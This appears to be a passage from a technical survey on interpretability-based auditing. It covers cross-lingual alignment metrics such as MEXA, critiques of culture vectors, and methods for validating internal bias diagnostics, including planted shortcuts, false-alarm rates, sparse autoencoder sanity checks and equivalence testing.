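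*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score that needs only about 100 translated sentences. It computes the cosine between every sentence in one language and every sentence in the other. A pair of translations counts as aligned if its cosine is higher than the cosine between either sentence and any non-matching sentence. The score is the share of aligned pairs.

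| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.80 | **0.84** | 0.72 |
| Swahili 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 | **0.88** |

In this invented example, the first and third pairs are aligned. The second is not, because English 2 is closer to Swahili 1 (0.85) than to its own translation (0.84), so the score is 2/3. The average cosine of the true pairs is 0.87, but a high average is weak evidence of alignment because in some languages unrelated sentences have similar vectors too. For Gemma 1, MEXA had a correlation of 0.93 with reading-comprehension accuracy across languages, compared with 0.77 for the average cosine.

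The average correlation was 0.90 across nine models, three tasks and two sets of translations. For example, Gemma 1 and Mistral 0.3 had nearly the same reading comprehension accuracy in English (85% and 84%), but Gemma 1 had higher average alignment with other languages (0.38 against 0.26) and higher average accuracy in them (56% against 45%).

For questions with four options, Kargaran and colleagues suggest a rough forecast:

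accuracy ≈ 0.25 + 0.75 × accuracy in English × MEXA score

A model with 88% accuracy in English and a score of 0.5 for Swahili should get about 58% in Swahili. A developer could use estimates like this to find languages that a model handles poorly and for which nobody has written a test. The researchers used Bible verses to compute scores for many such languages, although the correlation was somewhat lower than with modern text (0.88 against 0.93).

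Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) broadly confirmed the relationship for newer models in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*. They compared 27 measures of alignment across 44 languages. The table gives the highest correlation for each instruction-tuned model.

| Model | Sorting texts by topic | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
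| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These figures are optimistic because each comes from the best of 27 measures, and the best measure differed between models and tasks. A single language can also inflate a correlation. Ministral did far worse on Amharic than on the other languages. If one language lay ten standard deviations below the rest in both alignment and accuracy, the correlation would be about 0.7 even if the other 43 languages showed no relationship between the two.

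The amount of training data could also explain much of the correlation, since a model trained on more Finnish will probably align Finnish better with English and answer better in it. In Qwen3, languages that aligned well with English usually aligned well with other languages too, so the score may largely measure how well the model has learned a language. The score would still be useful for forecasting performance, but forcing Finnish vectors closer to English ones may not improve Finnish answers.

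Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, avoided this problem by comparing questions within one language. They took questions that a model answered correctly in English and split them by whether it also answered correctly in another language, such as French. Alignment was consistently higher for the questions it got right in both. The amount of French training data can't explain this difference, because both groups of questions are in French, but some questions may be easier than others.

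They then tried to repair the errors in Llama 3.1 8B by copying the vector from the English version of a question into the model's processing of the French version. This often corrected the answer when they copied from the middle layers. The English vector might have contained only the letter of the correct option, so they also copied vectors from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. These repaired fewer errors, so the letter can't be the whole explanation. But the matching English vector could still contain the meaning of an answer the model had already worked out, in which case copying it supplies the answer instead of correcting a misaligned representation of the French question.

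Attempts to improve alignment directly have been less successful. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that training encoders, models that represent text but don't write it, to align languages raised their alignment scores without reliably improving task performance. English also isn't always the right reference language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied models that learn a task from examples in one language and apply it in another. It found that alignment between the two languages tracks success better than their linguistic similarity does, though the strength of this relationship varies by task and model.

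Close alignment with English could even be a fault for cultural questions. A model that treats the Japanese question about pumpkins exactly like the English one will answer "orange". Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers sometimes differ between languages and recommend separate cultural tests for those cases.

### Whether one vector can stand for a culture

Many of the methods in earlier sections represent a group by its average vector. One objection to doing this for cultures is that it builds a stereotype into the audit. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, warns that such methods may reduce varied and changing cultures to "simplified feature vectors", and asks who decides which version of a culture counts as correct.

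*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) traces the concern about narrow pictures of cultures to Edward Said's criticism of Western writing that treated "the Orient" as exotic and uniform. The paper distinguishes flattening, which is any narrow picture of a culture, from stereotyping, where that picture consists of stock descriptions. An average can flatten a culture without stereotyping it. If half of a country's people answer 2 on a ten-point survey question and half answer 8, the average is 5, which nobody chose. A model that always answers 5 would match the country perfectly if only averages were compared.

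Such a measure can also improve when a model changes for the worse. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that as models moved closer to a culture's typical answers, their answers became less diverse and favoured the majority's views. An average from one topic also may not apply to another. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) notes that cultural dimensions are only partly correlated among people, so agreement with a country on a few issues is weak evidence of agreement on others.

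Veselovsky and colleagues computed a culture vector from the difference between prompts with and without a cultural context, and used it to steer a model's stories. Naming the country in the prompt, the usual alternative, made the stories more alike and more stereotyped. Steering made the stories fit the culture while keeping them about as varied as before, and it reduced the stereotypes. A single vector therefore need not produce a caricature. However, a language model judged which stories were stereotyped, and it may share the same stereotypes.

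How far this objection applies also depends on what the auditor wants the vector to describe. An average is bound to be a crude description of Turkish people, but it may accurately describe what a model does when it encounters the word "Turkey", precisely because the model's own representation is crude. The objection applies fully when the auditor uses the vector as the standard for a correct answer.

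Researchers have proposed setting that standard with measures that preserve the differences within a country. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) uses cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that examines how far a group's members agree and allows for several cultures in one country. The paper applies it to survey answers from ten countries on 12 subjects. Models often failed to show a consensus, or showed much more agreement than the real population. Under this approach, a model that always answers 5 for the divided country in the example would count as wrong.

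Members of a culture can also choose what the audit measures. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) asked citizens which aspects of life define their national culture and compared their priorities with those in models' descriptions of the same countries. Naseem proposes giving communities tools to inspect the parts of a model that affect them. Communities would still have to decide who speaks for them, but researchers would no longer make that decision alone. Naseem points out that most of these researchers come from Western countries.

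## How to validate an internal diagnostic

An internal diagnostic uses a model's representations to identify groups the model is likely to fail. It can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. Before relying on one, an auditor needs evidence that it detects failures planted on purpose, flags nothing when there are none, gives the same result with different random seeds, works on models and hospitals not used to design it, and provides information that counting errors by group would not.

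### How many alarms are real

Sensitivity is the share of failing groups that a diagnostic flags, and specificity is the share of sound groups that it does not flag. Suppose an auditor uses a diagnostic with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to examine 100 groups, 5 of which fail.

| | Failing groups | Sound groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
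| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 13.5 alarms, or 30%, are real. Specificity matters most because nearly all the groups are sound. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of real alarms to only 34%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 81%.

Retesting the flagged groups on new patients also reduces false alarms, as it does with slices. If errors in the two rounds are independent, the method flags about 3.2 groups that are failing and 0.95 that are not in both rounds, so 77% of the groups flagged twice are failing.

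Some methods limit the share of false alarms directly. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses Model-X knockoffs, a statistical technique, to test the features that sparse autoencoders find in a language model. The technique gives each feature an artificial copy that relates to the other features in the same way but has no link of its own with the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its copy. The limit was set at 10%, compared with the 70% of alarms that were false in the example above. The method made 129 discoveries, so on average no more than about 13 should be false.

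### Finding planted failures

A test with planted failures has four steps:

1. Add a pattern that predicts the label to the training data, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of one class.
2. Check that the model uses the pattern, by adding it to new images and counting how often the prediction changes.
3. Run the diagnostic and have someone who doesn't know the pattern interpret the result.
4. Repeat with weaker and stronger patterns, since the diagnostic's score should rise and fall with the model's reliance on them.

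Sharma's trials of matched erasure, described earlier, used a similar design. The check in step 2 is necessary because models don't learn every pattern in their data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five patterns in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The diagnostic, which analyses explanations of the classifiers' answers rather than their internal vectors, clearly identified three. It identified the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. This is a passing result, but four shortcuts are too few to estimate sensitivity, because finding three of four is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 99%.

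*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the percentage of dog photographs in a training set that had a coloured square added in the corner, from 0% to 100% at 17 levels, and trained a new network at each level. As the square became more common, a growing share of the pixels that the method marked as most important fell inside it, as they should.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a failure on the same kind of test, using classifiers trained with a shortcut at four strengths. A stronger shortcut makes a classifier rely less on real concepts, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. A method that scores the importance of those concepts should therefore give them lower scores. On photographs of faces, one concept-based method's scores instead had a correlation of −0.84 with accuracy. The scores were highest for the classifiers trained with the strongest shortcut, so an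 auditor would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers relied most on real concepts.

The way researchers plant a failure can also affect the result. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined models trained to have a known unusual behaviour and found that what interpretability methods reveal about them depends strongly on the training method. Planting the same failure in several ways is therefore safer.

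Auditors should also plant several kinds of failure. In *Revealing and Reducing Morphological Biases Using Implicit Neural Representations*, Engelson et al. report that vectors from general image networks such as CLIP don't adequately capture biases in anatomical shape. In their early trial, vectors that describe how a scan has to be deformed worked better for finding the affected groups. A diagnostic based on CLIP could therefore pass a test with planted hospital tags but miss a bias in anatomical shape.

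### An early test of explanation methods

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding the pattern to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as clean if the figure was below 10% for all three patterns.

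Four of the methods the researchers tested highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The researchers compared the highlighted areas with the tag's location, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and random images score well under 0.1. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods.

| Model being explained | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
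| Relies on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether a model relied on it or ignored it. On dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.76 for the clean model and 0.71 for the one that relied on the tag, so its scores did not distinguish the two.

Explanations of images without tags can't highlight a tag, which is a further problem for an engineer who doesn't suspect one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' explanations of ordinary images and concluded that none of the methods would reliably warn such an engineer.

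They also tested TCAV, which uses a model's internal representations to measure how much its predictions depend on a user-defined concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and raised fewer false alarms than the pixel methods. It missed the blur even when they tested for it.

In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who hadn't been warned about shortcuts gave it a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation. Among those who had been warned, only the people using TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. Explanations made people a little more cautious, but they rejected the classifier only if they also knew what to look for.

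*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut. Such comparisons are useful for evaluating explanation methods, but a hospital that buys a detector has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

### Staying silent when nothing is wrong

To measure false alarms, an auditor runs the diagnostic on models without a planted failure and on networks with random weights. The audio diagnostic raised no alarms on classifiers without shortcuts. This result is stronger evidence when the test includes more clean models. With ten clean models, a diagnostic with a 26% false-alarm rate would still raise no alarms in about one test in 20. It takes 29 clean models without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

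Running the diagnostic on a random network is a demanding control. Causal abstraction methods try to match parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof that existing methods of this kind can in general produce explanations even for random networks.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained sparse autoencoders with control versions. In the controls, parts of the autoencoder stay at or near their random starting values, and the rest is trained on a language model's representations.

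| Score | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting properties of text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one property without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An autoencoder that had learned little about the model would therefore still get good scores. However, one of the controls let each feature's direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start, so that control may still have learned something useful.

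The researchers also created artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for a fairness audit, because a feature specific to a small group would probably be rare.

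### Repeating the result

Many diagnostics involve random steps, such as fitting a probe or initializing a clustering algorithm. The auditor should repeat each step with new seeds and check that the diagnostic identifies the same groups as failing.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the reliability of the scores that researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders. The most reliable score measures how well a few features predict properties of text. Over five runs on the same autoencoder, it averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002.

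Another score, Spurious Correlation Removal, is closer to what a fairness auditor needs. It uses a probe trained on biased data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. Disabling the features most associated with gender should then remove the bias, and the score measures how much of it disappears. When Chanin disabled 500 features, the standard deviation across five runs was 0.022. The difference between two single runs varies √2 times as much, and with only five runs a 95% test multiplies that by 2.78:

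smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × 0.022 = 0.086

Chanin trained four similar variants of an autoencoder with three seeds each. At several settings of the removal score, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a developer who compared them using one seed would have picked a variant largely by luck.

Repeatability alone doesn't validate a score, because a score can be wrong in the same way every time. With 500 features disabled, the removal score fell as the autoencoders received more training. It took a test on artificial data with known features to show that the score also correlated negatively with the autoencoders' true quality when many features were disabled.

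### New conditions and new sites

Next, the auditor fixes every choice, including the layer and the alarm threshold, and applies the method to new models and patients. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) shows how much can change at this stage. Its audit examines a model's input columns and outputs rather than its internal vectors, but an internal diagnostic can fail in the same ways.

They simulated patients with 16 diseases, using three random seeds for each, and trained models to predict who was ill. In some simulations they planted a model problem by altering some data columns for disadvantaged patients without changing their true risk. In others they planted a label problem by reversing about 40% of uninsured patients' labels, compared with about 4% in the ordinary data.

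The diagnostic uses two measurements to identify the cause of a disparity. One replaces the suspect columns with values typical of better-off patients and records how much the predictions change. The other compares how far predictions are from the recorded labels in the affected group and in everyone else. The diagnostic subtracts the value each measurement has in a matched simulation with no planted problem, then attributes the disparity to the model or the labels, depending on which measurement rose more. For diabetes, the planted model problem raised the column measurement from 0.282 to 0.398, and the planted label problem raised the label measurement from 0.104 to 0.187.

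| Planted problem (48 cases each) | Diagnosed as model | Diagnosed as labels | No disparity found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Model | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Both | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Model, but with the wrong columns examined | 0 | 12 | 36 |

The first three rows give a score of 144 out of 144. However, the 48 cases without a problem also appear to serve as the matched comparison. If so, subtracting them from themselves gives zero, so they can't reveal false alarms.

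When both problems were present, the diagnostic identified only one, because its rule allows only one answer. The error was worse when Roy and colleagues gave it unrelated columns. It found no disparity in 36 of 48 cases and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, with no sign of an error. An auditor who erases group information from the wrong layer, or along a direction that represents something else, could get an equally convincing result showing no problem.

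Alarm thresholds also failed to carry over. Roy and colleagues added a monitor that tracks the gap between insurance groups in successive batches of 1,200 patients. At its standard setting, it detected 40 of 48 planted changes and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from simulations with one of the three seeds, and seven of the eight missed changes came from simulations with another. The seed with most of the misses had the noisiest starting data, which led the monitor to set a higher threshold. A hospital that copies another hospital's threshold may therefore get many more false alarms or miss many more changes, though an experiment with only three seeds can't show how often this would happen.

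### Adding something to error counts

When group labels are available, counting errors by group is easy, so an internal diagnostic has to work better than those counts on the same cases. One did in the study by Yang's team described earlier, where choosing the network with the least decodable group information led to smaller gaps between groups on new data than choosing the network with the smallest measured gap.

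One failing result comes from simulated brain scans. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) made 2,002 artificial scans by deforming a template brain. A deformation in one region marked the disease, and a deformation in another marked the group. The group deformation appeared in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. Each brain came in three versions: without the group deformation, with it next to the disease deformation, and with it on the opposite side of the brain. They trained networks on each version from the same five sets of starting weights, so they could attribute differences in the results to the group deformation.

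The table shows how many percentage points the feature added to the gap in true-positive rates.

| Training method | Feature near the disease | Feature far from the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22 | 17 |
| Unlearning | 12 | 5 |
| Reweighting | 0 | −1 |

Reweighting makes under-represented combinations of group and diagnosis count more in training. Unlearning trains the network until a second classifier can't identify the group from its representations. That classifier's accuracy fell to chance, but a 12-point gap in true-positive rates remained when the feature was near the disease. An auditor who checked only decodability, without comparing these rates, would have approved the network.

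The chance-level score was misleading. The published error rates imply that the network still diagnosed disease in about 73% of the brains with the feature and about 33% of those without it. Guessing from the diagnosis whether a brain had the feature would have been right about 70% of the time. The representations that produced the diagnoses must therefore have contained information about the feature, and a freshly trained probe should have found some of it.

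Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 85% to 79% on brains without the feature, where there was nothing to repair.

*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) measured how strongly each layer of a network encoded planted biases in similar scans. Stronger encoding did not necessarily mean that the network used the bias as a shortcut. The simulated groups are imaginary and real scans contain many more sources of bias, so the size of the gaps doesn't apply to real patients.

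*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether a new diagnostic method adds value. Analysts who don't know the answers would study the same cases using ordinary reasoning, standard diagnostics or the new method. In some cases the representation would be adequate, and analysts should report no problem. In others the evidence would fit several explanations, and the correct verdict would be "non-determined", an option that the *KAISEN* diagnostic lacked when both problems were present. The researchers have not yet run this test.

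### When a result is not significant

As noted earlier, failing to find a significant gap doesn't show that a model is fair. In the simulations by Roy and colleagues, the gap between age groups averaged 0.113 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. However, the smallest age group typically had only about 30 ill patients. The smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time is roughly:

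smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × rate × (1 − rate) / ill patients in the smallest group)

With a rate of 0.3 and 30 patients, the result is 0.33, three times the measured gap, so the test could not distinguish a fair model from one with a substantial gap.

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned similarly about TCAV. They found no significant difference between the concept scores of clean and shortcut-reliant models on ordinary images, and took this as a sign that the scores were highly similar. They might have found a difference with a larger test.

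An equivalence test can support a claim that a gap is negligible. It has three steps:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the largest gap that would be too small to matter. For miss rates, a margin of 0.05 means accepting up to five more missed cases per 100 ill patients in one group than in the other.
2. Measure the gap and calculate its 90% confidence interval.
3. Call the gap negligible only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

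The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. The examples below assume miss rates of about 20%.

| Ill patients per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 | Undetermined |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 | Negligible |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.017 | Real but negligible |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 | Too large |

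The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the results, as Abdullah X did, because afterward they can always find one wide enough to fit.

Showing that decodability and unfairness are unrelated also requires many models. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, an auditor would need about 70 to show that the true correlation lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

### A one-page audit record

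Roy and colleagues recommend reporting what an audit could have detected as well as what it found, including the smallest detectable gap and the columns it examined. The record below is an example from an invented audit of a chest X-ray detector. Its last row lists results that would overturn the finding. The auditor should write these down before running the intervention.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
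| Claim | The detector misses fluid around the lungs more often in patients under 40 than in those aged 60 to 80, and age information inside the model causes part of the gap. |
| Groups | 2,000 ill patients in each age group, from a hospital that supplied no data for training the detector or designing the method. Ages come from hospital records. |
| Layer | The penultimate layer of the version in use, chosen before the audit. |
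| Baseline | A fair model would show an average gap of 0.01 on this test set. |
| Intervention | Erase age from the layer, keeping the prediction weights and cut-off unchanged. Repeat 20 times with shuffled ages. |
| Outcome | The miss rates are 0.28 and 0.20, a gap of 0.08. Erasing age reduces the gap to 0.03. Erasing shuffled ages leaves it at 0.08. |
| Uncertainty | The 95% interval for the original gap is 0.05 to 0.11, and the smallest detectable gap is about 0.035. The 90% interval for the remaining gap is 0.008 to 0.052, which slightly exceeds the margin of 0.05, so the audit has not shown that the remaining gap is negligible. |
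| Evidence that would overturn the finding | The original gap disappears when radiologists recheck the labels or when the auditor compares patients with equally severe disease. Erasing random directions of the same size narrows the gap as much as erasing age does. Erasing age doesn't narrow the gap at a second hospital. |
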